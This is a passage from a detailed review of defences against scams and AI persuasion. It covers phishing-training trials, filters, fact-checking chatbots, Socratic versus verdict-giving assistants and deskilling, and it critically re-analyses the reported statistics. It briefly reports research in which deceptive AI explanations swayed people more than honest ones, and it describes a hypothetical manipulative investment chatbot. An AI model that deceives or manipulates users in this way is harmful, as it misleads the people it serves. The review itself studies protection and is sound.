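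Scam protection depends more on facts than moral advice does. According to the Oxford project page, deferring to others about facts seems much less problematic than deferring to them about values. Whether a firm is on the official register is a fact, so the teacher gives up very little by letting software look it up, and an assistant that responds with "Do you think it is registered?" wastes her time. How much of her pension she is willing to risk and what she wants the money for depend on her values. "This is too risky for you" combines a factual claim with a value judgment. An assistant can estimate how likely she is to lose the money, but it should ask her how much losing it would matter.

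## The phishing precedent: training against email filters

Employers have used filters and training against phishing for about 20 years. A phishing email is disguised as a message from someone the reader trusts, such as her bank or IT department, to get her to click a link, open an attachment or type in her password. Most large organizations filter incoming email and train their staff to spot what gets through. This is the longest test of the two approaches outside the laboratory. Employees are at work and thinking about something else when the message arrives, and software records whether they click.

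Ho, Mirian and colleagues write in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025) that the US Department of Health and Human Services recommends monthly simulated phishing attacks as training for medium and large healthcare organizations. Selling this kind of training is a multibillion-dollar industry.

### How each defense works

An email filter scores each message before delivery, checking for signs such as a mismatched sender or a disguised link, and blocks the worst. Organizations often set their filters permissively to avoid false alarms, as Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun explain in *Phishing in Organizations* (2021). A suspicious message that scores below the blocking threshold can be delivered with a warning at the top.

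Embedded training starts with a fake attack:

1. The employer sends its staff a simulated phishing email.
2. Anyone who clicks the link lands on a page that says the email was a test.
3. The page points out the signs she missed, and may include a quiz or a video.
4. She works through the lesson or closes the page.

People who don't click get no lesson. The method's inventors used learning science to argue that people should learn well by making a real decision and getting immediate feedback. The teacher's Friday-morning lesson on false deadlines relies on the same idea, but people get an embedded lesson while they are trying to do something else.

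### The UC San Diego Health trial

In 2023, UC San Diego Health randomly divided 19,789 employees into five groups. Each month for eight months, it sent each person one simulated phishing email drawn from a set of ten. Four of the groups got a lesson if they clicked. The lesson was either a page to read or an interactive exercise, and either generic or adapted to the email that had fooled them. The fifth group, the control group, saw only an error message.

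Averaged over the ten emails, 13.76% of the control group clicked, compared with 12.04% of the training groups. The choice of email mattered far more. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on a request to reset their Outlook password, but 30.8% clicked on a supposed change to the vacation policy. Training made almost no difference to clicks on the vacation email.

The gap between the groups is therefore 1.7 percentage points, which Ho and colleagues round to 2% in their introduction. UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don’t Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams* describes it as a 2% reduction in the likelihood of clicking, which sounds like a relative reduction, but the relative reduction is about an eighth. After adjusting for the emails people received and other factors, the researchers estimate that training reduced the odds of clicking (clicks divided by non-clicks)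 by 9.5%, so the effect is small by any of these measures.

It is even less useful to an organization than it sounds, because an attacker may need only one click. If 20 untrained employees receive the same email and act independently, the chance that at least one of them clicks is

1 − (1 − 0.1376)²⁰

or about 95%. With training it is 92%. The teacher is in a better position, since no colleague can lose her pension by clicking. If training helped her as much as it helped these employees, she would make an eighth fewer mistakes. That is worth a few minutes of her time, but she would still need other protection.

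Ho and colleagues give two reasons for the weak effect. First, staff got a lesson only if they clicked, and in a typical month only about 10% did, although 56% clicked at least once over the eight months. Second, most people who got a lesson ignored it. Over half of the training sessions ended within 10 seconds, and people completed only 24% of them. The results are therefore good evidence about what employers get from such programs, but much weaker evidence about what people would learn if they paid attention.

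Interactive lessons may have worked better. Among people who received one, those who had completed a lesson had 19% lower odds of clicking on a later email than those who hadn't (95% confidence interval 10% to 27%). If 20% of those who hadn't completed a lesson clicked, this reduction in odds would mean that about 16.8% of those who had would click, a 16% lower risk.

But employees chose whether to finish, and those who did may already have been more careful. Ho and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole difference, because people who finished a static lesson did no better than people who didn't. Their argument is reasonable but not decisive. Employees had to answer every question to finish an interactive lesson, but only had to click at the bottom of the page to finish a static one, so finishing the interactive version may be a better sign of conscientiousness.

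The hospital system also requires an online security course every year. How recently employees had taken it made no significant difference to how often they clicked. There was no untrained group for comparison, so a course with a permanent benefit would produce the same result. A permanent benefit is unlikely, though, because earlier studies found that what people learn from such courses fades within a few months.

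### Training that may have done harm

Lain and colleagues had earlier reported a worse result from a company with businesses ranging from logistics to finance. Over 15 months in 2019 and 2020, the company sent eight simulated phishing emails to 14,733 employees. Half of them saw a training page whenever they fell for one. This half clicked on about 6.1% of the emails (3,593 clicks), compared with about 5.2% (3,087 clicks) for the other half. The half with training also went on to do something dangerous, such as entering a password, 27% more often.

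The researchers suggest that the training page gave people a false sense of security. In a questionnaire after the experiment, 43% of those who remembered the page said it had made them feel safe, and 40% said the company was protecting them from bad emails. Some of them may have thought a security system had caught a real attack. This explanation is plausible, but only 151 of the 1,000 people invited completed the questionnaire, and their answers can't show that feeling safe caused the extra clicks. The lesson was voluntary, so the experiment didn't test compulsory training.

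The results of this trial and the one at UC San Diego Health differ on whether training helps or harms, but in both trials training changed the click rate by less than two percentage points.

Warnings did much better. A third of the employees got simulated attacks with a short warning, and another third got a detailed warning that listed reasons for suspicion. People without warnings clicked on 10.1% of the emails, compared with 3.6% with the short warning and 3.3% with the detailed one. The difference between the two kinds of warning was not significant, so explaining the reasons added little or no protection. This should discourage people who want an assistant to teach through its explanations, although the experiment didn't measure what employees learned from the listed reasons.

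The comparison also unfairly favored the warnings, because the company put them on its simulated attacks but not on legitimate emails that its filter flagged as suspicious. Employees could learn that a warning always meant an attack. A real filter would sometimes put a warning on the accountant's reminder, and employees might start to ignore the warnings.

### Staff reporting as a shared defense

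The same company gave its staff a button for reporting suspicious emails. Security software checked each reported message more slowly and aggressively than the ordinary filter could, and IT staff reviewed some of its decisions. This combines the two approaches, because people notice what the filter missed and the organization can then block it for everyone else.

Lain and colleagues estimate that if a phishing campaign reached 100 employees, between 8 and 25 of them would report it. About 10% of reports arrived within five minutes and 30% to 40% within half an hour. So if q is the chance that one recipient reports the email within a given time, and n people receive it independently, the chance of at least one report is

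1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

For 100 recipients, the chance that at least one has reported the email is between 55% and 92% after five minutes, and at least 91% after half an hour, calculated the same way as for clicks. A large group of employees will probably include both someone who falls for the email and someone who reports it.

Reporting therefore doesn't require everyone to be good at spotting phishing. Employees were right in 68% of their reports, or 79% if ordinary spam counts as a correct report. Software handled most of the reports, so IT staff dealt with only about 1.5 emails a day from more than 21,000 people with the button. Over the last five months, the reports uncovered 252 real phishing campaigns comprising 28,830 emails. Employees kept reporting throughout the experiment, and those told they had correctly reported an attack went on to report more.

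The teacher has no colleagues, but the provider of her assistant could pool reports from all its customers. If someone else reported the investment chatbot on Tuesday, the assistant could warn her on Thursday. This would work better for a website or payment account that the scammer uses with many victims than for the wording of the messages, since a chatbot can write something different for each person.

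### A lesson or a reminder

If training sometimes helps people who barely look at it, its content may not be the reason. Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024), in *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, tested this with 4,554 employees of a company in Switzerland, who each received three simulated phishing attacks over six weeks. Some of those who entered their login details saw a training page. Others got an email the next morning, copied to their manager, saying that another failure would mean compulsory training. A control group received no follow-up.

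The table covers only people who entered their details at least once and then had a chance to improve.

| What people received | Clicked on two emails | Clicked on all three | Entered details twice | Entered details all three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 37.0% | 15.0% | 23.6% | 7.9% |
| Training page | 33.1% | 12.6% | 21.2% | 0.7% |
| Deterrent email | 26.5% | 6.6% | 14.0% | 1.5% |

Compared with the control group, the training page significantly reduced how often people entered their details, but not how often they clicked. The deterrent email reduced both. In a direct comparison, people who got deterrent emails clicked less than those who got the training, and training was no better at stopping people from entering their details.

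Lain and colleagues conclude that embedded training works by reminding people of the threat. In interviews, even the most vulnerable employees said they had learned nothing new or useful from the lesson. If so, the training is closer to a nudge than a boost, because it prompts people to use knowledge they already have. Its effect should then wear off when the reminders stop.

The experiment supports this conclusion but doesn't prove it. The deterrent email involved a threat and the person's manager, so it may have worked through fear as well as memory. Each row of the table covers only 127 to 151 people, and six weeks was too short to see how long either effect lasted. The interviews give some support to the earlier explanation about false security, because some employees thought the training page meant the IT department had stopped a real attack.

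The researchers also offered a box of chocolates for correctly reporting an attack, but this had no visible benefit. Compulsory training didn't significantly help the people who failed most often. Training people the next day seemed to work as well as training them immediately, which is mildly encouraging for the teacher's Friday-morning lesson, although both versions may have worked only as reminders.

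### Why the same people keep clicking

People who click on one simulated phishing email are more likely to click on the next. In 17 simulated campaigns at a university, employees clicked 20.0% of the time after clicking on the previous email, compared with 9.3% when they hadn't. The earlier click, or the lesson after it, might have made them more vulnerable, or they might have been more vulnerable all along. Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these explanations in *Research Note—Breaking Bad Email Habits*, using 192,840 records from the campaigns.

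A simple comparison makes the lesson look bad partly because only people who click get it. Hydari and colleagues adjusted for each person's history of clicks and reports, and for stable differences between people. Without either adjustment, people who clicked were 11.6 percentage points more likely to click next time. The difference fell to 1.4 points after adjusting only for stable differences, and to 7.1 points after making both adjustments. They think the true effect probably lies between 1.4 and 7.1 points.

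They also say that stable differences may account for roughly 85% to 90% of the apparent effect of clicking, but this figure uses the lower estimate. With the higher estimate, the adjustments remove only about 40% of the effect. Stable differences clearly matter, but it is less certain that they explain most repeat clicking. To the extent that they do, another short lesson may not help the people who click most, who may need stronger technical protection.

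The effect of a click also depended on the persuasion tactics in the next email. It was 4.1 points when that email used none of the same tactics and 11.1 points when it used exactly the same ones. This supports the part of the fading rule that gives each tactic its own level.

The design of the training page seemed to matter too. When the page had none of the features the researchers studied, a click raised the chance of clicking next time by 6.2 points. The increase was only 1.3 points when the page discussed the emotions or mental shortcuts that the email had exploited, and 0.1 points when it also encouraged people to report attacks. Repeat clicking was slightly more common after pages that marked the suspicious parts of the email.

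These differences may not come from the pages. Nobody assigned the designs at random, and every page that discussed emotions or shortcuts followed an email that aroused curiosity. People who fell for curiosity emails were less likely to click next time anyway. An employer could test the designs properly by randomly showing different pages to people who had clicked on the same email.

Hydari and colleagues also worry that a friendly training page teaches people that clicking is harmless. Employees who spent at least 20 seconds on the page were slightly more likely to click again than those who left within 10 seconds. But people may have stayed longer because they knew less to begin with. Since everyone who clicked saw a lesson, we can't tell from the data what would have happened without one.

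### Studies that found large gains

Some studies report much better results. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues, 2025) followed more than 1,300 employees at 20 companies for a year. Anyone who fell for a simulated attack had to complete a short course before returning to normal work. The failure rate fell from 8.5% in January to an average of 4.2% in the last three months.

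This study had no untrained control group, and the emails varied widely in difficulty. One fooled 36% of its recipients and two fooled nobody. Staff also took long summer vacations, and new employees joined during the year. The training may have helped, but easier emails could have produced the same fall.

Tóth and colleagues also say that people who received feedback after failing were 70% less likely to fail again. They base this on the finding that about 70% of people who failed once never did so again, which is not a 70% reduction in risk. Even if nobody learned anything and everyone had a 5.1% chance of failing each of ten tests (the average failure rate), about 41% of people would fail at least once, and 78% of those would fail exactly once.

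Other studies have the same weakness. Ho and colleagues point out that Hillman and colleagues, and Kumaraguru and colleagues in one of their workplace studies, saw failures decline over time but had no true control group. Siadati and colleagues studied 19,000 employees and also concluded that training helped, but they relied on a statistical model because their study didn't randomly assign the training. Caputo and colleagues did run a randomized trial, and they found no significant difference after three rounds of simulated attacks.

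Laboratory studies have more often found that training works. Their participants are volunteers who know they are there to learn, and in one study they spent 15 minutes on the material. So control groups don't fully explain why laboratory and workplace results differ. People may well be able to learn to spot phishing in 15 minutes, even if few employees will spend that long on training.

### What the filter stops

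HealthTech's *Out Phishing* (2025) reports that UC San Diego Health receives about 30 million emails a month and that its filter blocks half of them. The article adds that even with a 99.9% success rate, about 15,000 potentially malicious emails could still get through.

The 99.9% is only an illustration. Nobody in the article claims to have measured it, so it isn't comparable to the 1.7-point benefit of training. The 15,000 comes from taking 0.1% of the 15 million blocked emails, many of which may have been ordinary spam. The article doesn't give the number of attacks that reached staff or of legitimate emails that the filter blocked. It appeared in a trade magazine with links to CDW, which sells IT products.

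The value of training depends heavily on what share of attacks the filter really catches. If it did catch 99.9%, cutting clicks by an eighth would do as much good as raising that share to 99.9125%. If it caught only 90%, the training would be equivalent to raising it to 91.25%. Even a small improvement in a filter could be difficult, however, because the attacks that still get through are the hardest to detect.

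An accident during the trial allows a better comparison of filtering and training. The organization normally exempts its simulated attacks from Microsoft's email filter so that they reach staff. In two of the months, it made a mistake in the settings for one part of the control group, and the filter quarantined nearly all of the simulated attacks sent to those people. Elsewhere, training prevented about an eighth of the clicks.

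This comparison probably makes the filter look more effective than it is, because the test emails came from a security company's library of templates and a determined attacker would write something new. It also shows that employees train on some emails that would never have reached them in real life, when they need practice recognizing the ones that can get past the filter.

Ho and colleagues think organizations with limited money may do better to spend it on technical protection. They suggest, for example, a password manager that fills in a password only on the correct website. If an employee lands on a convincing copy of her company's login page, the password manager doesn't fill anything in. Like the silent check that confirms a call comes from the daughter's phone, this works without anyone having to recognize a fake.

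Scott Currie, the security chief at UC San Diego Health, helped with the study but still runs the simulations. He told HealthTech that even a marginal benefit is worth having, partly because the simulations keep staff talking about security. He is also running more live sessions designed for particular departments, which he considers by far the most effective method. The article gives no data on how well these sessions work.

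### How far the comparison goes

Phishing is easier to filter than most manipulation. Whether a login page belongs to the employer is a matter of fact, and a program can compare a link's real destination with the address it displays. In the teacher's conversation, the chatbot may be the one advertised, so the filter would have to judge whether praise is insincere or a deadline is false. The DISARM researchers found that two people often disagreed about which tactic a message used. A manipulation filter will therefore probably make more mistakes than an email filter, except where it can rely on facts such as the official register.

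The same difference makes it harder to teach people to recognize persuasion. An employee can learn to check the address behind a link, but no single check reveals insincere praise. If training barely works on phishing, people who favor filtering can reasonably doubt that it would work better against a persuasive chatbot.

People who favor boosting can answer that these programs are a weak form of it. Employees don't ask for the lesson, which interrupts their work and usually lasts a few seconds. The statistics training whose benefit lasted 15 weeks took up to two hours. Under Hertwig's first rule, a nudge is likely to be more efficient when people lack the motivation to learn, and the workplace trials found roughly that. The teacher would also be protecting her own pension, so she has more reason to pay attention than an employee protecting her employer's network.

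This is a fair defense of training for people who want it, but a bank that sent a lesson to all its customers would probably meet the same lack of interest as these employers did. Training can work for the few who finish it but do little for everyone else.

The trials also counted clicks on fake attacks without checking whether training made people ignore legitimate emails, so they don't show whether people became more discerning or just more distrustful. The fake attacks arrived about once a month, and none could hold a conversation. Later sections cover how rarity makes people miss more attacks and what changes when an AI persuader can talk back.

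Still, the results suggest two changes to the test messages proposed earlier for the teacher's inbox. First, she shouldn't have to fall for a test to get a lesson. At UC San Diego Health, giving these lessons only to people who fell for a test left about 90% untaught in a typical month. Her assistant could instead ask her to judge every test and some honest messages, and give her feedback on each. Second, the tests should imitate the manipulation that gets past her filter, since she won't often see the kind it catches.

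## Whether Socratic assistants build lasting judgment

More than half of the phishing lessons at UC San Diego Health ended within ten seconds. A Socratic assistant is harder to ignore, because it asks questions while the teacher is deciding whether to send the $20,000. People who favor boosting hope that after enough of these conversations she will ask herself the same questions without the assistant.

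A conversation like this can have three good results, which people often confuse. The teacher may give up her mistaken belief in the fund, she may judge offers better while using the assistant, or she may judge a new offer better without it. Only the third would make the assistant a long-term boost.

### Correcting a belief

In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had people talk with a chatbot instructed to argue against a conspiracy theory they believed. Belief fell by 16.8 points on a 100-point scale in one study and by 12.3 in another.

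In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues tried the same method on 1,224 Americans. Each participant wrote down an antisemitic theory they believed and their evidence for it. Some then debated the theory with the chatbot Claude 3.5 Sonnet, some chatted with Claude about working from home, and some only read a statement that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory. The debate lowered belief by 13.1 points compared with the chat about working from home (95% confidence interval 10.5 to 15.7), and by 9.3 points compared with the statement.

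Rabb and colleagues estimate that 49% of the original effect remained after about five weeks. Average belief in the debate group fell from 82.3 to 67.4, then rose only to 70.3 over that period. The estimate is lower than these averages suggest, mainly because belief in the comparison group had also fallen by then.

These results show that a short conversation can correct a belief for weeks, but they don't show that anyone became better at judging evidence. The chatbot seems to work by supplying facts. Rani and colleagues describe follow-up research by Costello's team in which the effect disappeared when the chatbot had to persuade people without counterevidence. If an assistant told the teacher that the fund isn't on the official register, she might still distrust the fund a month later. But if the next offer were for a gold mine, what she learned about the fund wouldn't help her judge it.

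### A month with a fact-checking chatbot

Rani and colleagues measured both aided and unaided judgment. Their participants completed three sessions, two weeks apart. In each session, they judged two real and two fake news items alone, discussed them with a chatbot for up to nine rounds, judged them again, and then judged new items alone. Of the 105 people who started, 28 dropped out and 10 failed attention checks, which left 67.

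The chatbot was GPT-4o with access to web search results. It had misclassified 6 of the original 55 news items, so the researchers removed those and used the other 49.

| Comparison | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| With the chatbot, compared with just before | +21.3 on average (+22.4, +15.3 and +26.1 in the three sessions) |
| Alone at the start of the session, week 4 compared with week 0 | −6.8, not significant (95% confidence interval −15.3 to +1.7) |
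| Alone just after using the chatbot, week 4 compared with week 0 | −15.3, significant |

The scores at the start of each session are the better measure of lasting judgment, because two weeks had passed since the previous conversation. These scores make a large improvement unlikely, since even the top of the confidence interval is a gain of less than two points.

The evidence that the chatbot did harm is weaker. The 15.3-point fall came almost entirely from fake items, where accuracy dropped by about 13 points every two weeks, while accuracy on real items hardly changed. If people had only become more trusting, they should have accepted more real items too. So they seem to have become worse at telling real items from fake ones, at least at the end of a session.

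But Rani and colleagues acknowledge that no group did the same sessions without AI, so something other than the chatbot may have caused the fall. They suggest that fatigue may have contributed, since the last test came at the end of a 40-minute session. Ordinary fatigue would have lowered the week 0 scores too, so it could explain the decline only if it got worse, perhaps because people had lost interest by their third session. The later fakes may also have been harder to spot, which matters when each person judges only a handful. If scores would have fallen by 15 points or more without the chatbot, then it did no harm and may even have helped.

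The study also didn't test a Socratic assistant. The chatbot had instructions to "very effectively persuade users to align their belief with the ground truth", and people who started with the wrong answer changed it in 81% of conversations. But it wasn't designed to teach a method or to withdraw its help. The researchers suggest testing Socratic questioning next.

Some participants thought they had learned a lot. Eighteen of the 67 began skeptical of the AI and grew more confident in it over the month. One of them said in week 4 that the AI had taught them to check whether several credible sources carried a story, which is good advice and close to lateral reading. But according to the chatbot's instructions, users couldn't look anything up. If that was also true in the unaided test, this participant couldn't have used the method there. Either way, accuracy didn't improve on average, so a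 company can't rely on users' reports of feeling better informed to show that its assistant teaches them.

### What the guiding questions can tell us

The chatbot sometimes asked guiding questions, such as "What details can you verify?" Rani and colleagues used a language model to label 21 strategies in the conversations, then correlated each with how accurately people judged fake items. Guiding questions had a correlation of 0.46 with accuracy before the chatbot helped, a weak negative correlation of −0.18 with accuracy during the conversation, and a correlation of 0.29 with accuracy afterward.

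Participants' good judgment may have led the chatbot to ask questions, rather than the questions improving their judgment, because the chatbot knew both the right answer and the participant's first answer. When someone had correctly called an item fake, it could ask what they had noticed, but when someone was wrong, it had to argue. This would also explain why people did worse at the start when the chatbot gave the answer immediately (−0.31) or compared the claim with known facts (−0.40). The researchers lean toward the interpretation that people who favor Socratic assistants would prefer, which is that questions slow users down at first but teach them something.

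The sample also seems small. Judging by the percentages, the analysis had 48 observations, and guiding questions appeared in 40 of them, so the correlations compare those 40 with only eight others. With 21 strategies and three sets of scores, the researchers could have calculated up to 63 correlations, and about three of those would look significant by chance. The correlation with later unaided accuracy was barely significant (p = 0.047). Researchers need to assign guiding questions at random to find out whether they teach people anything.

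### Explanations framed as questions

*Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment comparing questions with explanations. The 204 participants judged whether statements about socially divisive topics were logically valid. Some got no feedback, some got an explanation from an AI system that was always correct, and some got the same kind of information phrased as a question.

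Suppose the investment chatbot tells the teacher, "The fund grew last year, so it will grow this year." An explanation might be "This doesn't follow, because past growth doesn't guarantee future growth." The question version is "If a fund grew last year, does it follow that it will grow this year?" The question contains most of the explanation but leaves her to decide whether the conclusion follows.

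People who were asked questions were better at spotting logically flawed statements than people who got explanations or no feedback. This is encouraging because a correct explanation reveals more of the answer than a question does. It suggests that people reason better when they have to finish the argument themselves. It is just as important to know whether they still accepted sound arguments.

But people had the feedback while they judged, and the questions came from a system that already had the answer. The result therefore supports using questions in a warning, though it doesn't show that the teacher would later ask them herself.

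Microsoft's design guidance *AI-framed questioning* recommends putting questions beside AI output to promote critical thinking. It warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and recommends testing them with real users. The notices in the AI Watchdog experiment also contained questions, but the experiment included no later test without them.

Danry and colleagues' later work shows why logic alone won't protect the teacher. In *Deceptive explanations by large language models lead people to change their beliefs* (2025), 589 participants judged news headlines with the help of AI explanations. Deceptive explanations were more persuasive than honest ones. People found explanations less credible when the logic was invalid, so some skill at logic may help. But a persuader can make a valid argument from false premises. "Every fund our economist approves has doubled, and he has approved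 this one" contains no obvious fallacy, but the teacher can find out whether the economist exists only by looking him up.

### Tutoring with and without answers

Education researchers have done more to test people after taking the AI away. The closest comparison to a Socratic assistant comes from Bastani and colleagues (2025), who gave high school students GPT-4 while they practiced mathematics. The students later did worse without it. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* that a second version of the tutor, designed to support learning, partly reduced the harm.

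Liu and colleagues ran three randomized experiments with 1,222 people. In the first, participants worked through 12 fraction problems, some with a GPT-5 assistant that already had the solutions and would give them on request. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. People who had used the assistant solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while people who had worked alone solved 74% and skipped 11%.

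Part of that gap came from a flaw in the design. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, but people with the assistant could pass by copying its answers. The rule therefore removed 43 people from the group without AI and only 6 from the group with it, which left more weak students in the AI group. In the second experiment, the researchers decided whom to exclude using a test taken before anyone had help. The gap shrank to six points (71% against 77%) but was still significant, while the difference in skipping no longer was. They report a similar pattern in a third experiment, on reading comprehension.

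How people used the assistant seemed to matter. In the second experiment, 61% of the people given the assistant said they mainly asked it for answers, and this group later solved 65% of the problems alone. The 27% who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as the group without AI. The few who didn't use the assistant did best, at 89%.

These groups had similar scores before the experiment, but people chose how to use the assistant. The 89% is a good reason for caution. Those participants did much better than the group without AI, although neither group got any help, so they were probably more able or more motivated in a way the short initial test missed. The same could be true of people who asked for hints.

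In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied adults learning something for work. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a Python library (a collection of ready-made code) that none of them had used. Half had a GPT-4o assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz on the library, without AI.

The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations. That is about 15 percentage points, though Shen and Tamkin give it as 17%, and Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports averages of 50% and 67%. With 26 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 1.3 standard deviations, so the effect could be modest or very large. The AI group did not finish significantly faster.

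The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. People without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them, which was probably good practice. This is worrying for protective assistants, because the teacher on Thursday also has to find what is wrong with something that looks fine.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the people who used AI into six patterns. In the three patterns with the heaviest reliance on AI, each with four people, average scores ranged from 24% to 39%. The seven people who asked only conceptual questions and fixed their own errors averaged 65%. Three people who asked for explanations along with code averaged 68%, and two who had the AI write the code and then asked it how the code worked averaged 86%. These groups are tiny, and people again chose their own approach.

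In both the fraction and the programming experiments, people who asked for hints or concepts did about as well as people with no AI. This suggests that not all assistance makes people worse. But to count as a boost, a Socratic assistant should leave people better than they would have been after practicing alone. Apart from the two programmers who averaged 86%, there is little sign of that in these experiments.

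These were also immediate tests. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) tested 55 students' recall twice. Straight after the session, 24% of those who had used AI couldn't recall any of their code, compared with 4% of those who hadn't. At the later test, the figures were 41% and 4%. Remembering code isn't the same as being able to program, and the 4% is one person. Still, the gap grew with time, so an immediate test may understate what people lose.

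### From fractions to fraud

The finding that transfers best beyond fractions is that people learn less when someone else does the work. If an assistant always tells the teacher which messages are manipulative, she gets no practice at deciding, just as the people who asked for answers got no practice at fractions. The increase in skipping could also matter, if it replicates, because looking up a firm is tedious and someone used to instant answers may give up sooner.

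Good tutoring may not work as well for teaching people to spot manipulation as it does for teaching mathematics. The rules for subtracting fractions stay the same, but scammers can change their approach as soon as people recognize it. A mathematics student also finds out quickly whether her answer was right, while someone trying to spot manipulation often doesn't.

She also has to notice that there is a problem to solve, which is easier with a fraction on a worksheet than with a compliment from a friendly chatbot. And people don't always use the skill they have. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), participants rated comments, some of which contained fallacies. When the comments had no author label, participants rated the fallacious ones 1.47 points lower than the sound ones. The difference was 1.28 points when the comments were labeled as written by AI, and only 0.42 when they were labeled as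 written by a human. The participants could evidently recognize bad reasoning, but they penalized it much less when they thought it came from a person, and a course in logic wouldn't fix that.

The teacher has one advantage over the programmers, who were learning an unfamiliar library. Most people can already tell true news from false fairly well when asked, so an assistant may only have to get her into the habit of stopping to ask whether a story is true. Habits form through repetition in everyday life, so a 15-minute experiment can't test whether an assistant builds one.

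The education research is a good reason to doubt assistants that only give verdicts, but it is much weaker evidence that Socratic assistants would build resistance to manipulation.

### A trial that could settle it

Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, argues that existing measurements can't tell us whether AI erodes the formation of skills across the population. Records of AI use show what people produce with it, but not what they could do alone. Fan proposes linking those records, with users' consent, to independent tests, while varying at random whether the AI supplies answers, hints, feedback or evaluation. A trial for protective assistants could follow the same plan with four groups:

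| Group | What participants do for eight weeks |
|---|---|
| No practice | Take the tests only |
| Practice alone | Judge each message, then learn whether they were right |
| Verdict assistant | Get a verdict with reasons, judge the message, then learn whether they were right |
| Socratic assistant | Answer questions about the message, judge it, then learn whether they were right |

The three practice groups would see the same messages, half of them honest. Both assistants would use the same model with the same information, so neither could do better just by having more information. The group that practices alone is essential because if the Socratic group only matched it, the learning would have come from the feedback and the questions would have added nothing.

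Everyone would take an unaided test before the eight weeks, a few days after them and again three months later. Testing and practicing on separate days would avoid the fatigue that complicates the results of Rani and colleagues. Each test would have 20 manipulative and 20 honest conversations, chosen at random for each person so that no test was consistently harder. Some of the manipulative ones would use tactics that nobody had practiced. Participants could look up firms and sources, because otherwise the test would not measure whether they had learned to check. The researchers would report d′ and the threshold for suspicion separately.

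People behave differently when they know they are being tested, so participants should also agree at the start to one test at an unannounced time. For example, a shopping chatbot could try to steer them toward a worse deal, with a small bonus at stake, and the researchers would record what they chose.

The trial would need many more people than most of these experiments had. Suppose the Socratic assistant improves unaided judgment by 0.2 standard deviations, about the size of the effect in the second fraction experiment. An 80% chance of detecting that would require about 390 people in each group at the final test. Rani and colleagues lost 27% of their participants over four weeks, and Rabb and colleagues lost 27% over about five. With the same losses, the trial would have to start with about 2,150 people, and probably more, because it would run for three months and the researchers would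 want to make several comparisons.

If the Socratic assistant is tiresome, the people who keep using it will be the most motivated, and they might have done well anyway. The researchers should therefore try to test everyone they assigned to a group, including people who stopped using the assistant. They also have to make sure that participants don't use AI on the unaided test. Shen and Tamkin found that between a quarter and a third of participants in two of their pilot studies used AI when they weren't supposed to, and they had to change recruitment platforms and check screen recordings to prevent it.

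Even a clear win for the Socratic assistant on the final test wouldn't make it the better choice for everyone, because it may protect people less while it is running. Suppose that out of 100 manipulative messages, the teacher catches 95 with a verdict assistant and 80 with a Socratic one. Without any assistant, she catches 60 if she trained with verdicts and 70 if she trained with questions. If a is the advantage of the verdict assistant while it is running, and u is the advantage of Socratic training when no assistant is there, the two protect her equally well when the share of manipulation that arrives while the assistant is running is

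s = u / (u + a)

Here that is 10 / (10 + 15), or 40%, assuming verdicts and questions lead to the same number of false alarms. She is safer with verdicts if more than 40% of the attempts to manipulate her come through the phone that runs the assistant, rather than through her landline or at the front door. Below 40%, she is safer with questions.

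## Whether relying on a filter erodes detection skill

In the tutoring experiments, people who let the AI give them answers did worse when they later worked on their own. A filter does even more of the user's work, because the teacher never sees the messages it removes. Critics worry that after a few years of using a filter, she would be worse at recognizing manipulation than if she had never installed it. Researchers call this deskilling, which means losing an ability because a tool now does the task.

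But she could also start missing more manipulation without losing any ability. She might be reading less carefully, for example, which would be much easier to fix.

### Four ways a filter could make its user worse

One way relying on a filter could erode detection skill is through lack of practice. If the filter deletes nearly every false deadline, a user rarely has to judge one and never finds out which ones would have fooled her.

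The prevalence effect makes rare targets easier to miss. After a thousand honest messages, someone who relies on a filter no longer expects a false deadline, though she may still know exactly what one looks like.

Complacency means checking less because a filter is already checking. When a message from an investment chatbot arrives, a user may assume that the filter would have stopped it if anything were wrong.

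In risk compensation, a person who uses a filter acts more boldly because she feels protected. She might start answering calls from strangers or clicking on investment advertisements that she used to avoid. Her judgment of each message could be as good as ever, but she would face more attempts to manipulate her.

These effects should fade at different speeds if she switches the filter off:

| Mechanism | What has changed | What should happen once she knows the filter is off |
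|---|---|---|
| Lack of practice | Her ability to judge | It recovers slowly, because she has to relearn |
| Prevalence effect | How often she expects manipulation | It fades as she meets more manipulation |
| Complacency | How carefully she checks | It ends quickly, unless careless reading has become a habit |
| Risk compensation | How many risks she takes | It ends quickly, but she can't take back money or personal details she has already given away |

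Complacency and risk compensation depend on what the user believes about the filter, so both will continue if it stops working without the user's knowledge. The employees who felt safer after seeing a phishing training page may have experienced something similar, although a training page isn't a filter.

### Why people miss rare attacks

Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in *Hacking The Human*, tested the prevalence effect with email. Each participant handled 300 emails in a simulated clerical job, and 1%, 5% or 20% of the emails were attacks. Attacks at the 1% rate were significantly more likely to succeed. Accuracy followed a logarithmic curve, so each halving of the attack rate reduced accuracy by about the same amount. Sawyer and Hancock call this a "prevalence paradox" because the more attacks the software stops, the more likely people are to miss the ones that remain.

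The experiment was small, with 33 participants, all students, according to the security company Kaspersky. If the three groups were equal in size, only 11 people worked at the 1% rate. Each saw three attacks, so the main finding would depend on how they handled 33 emails.

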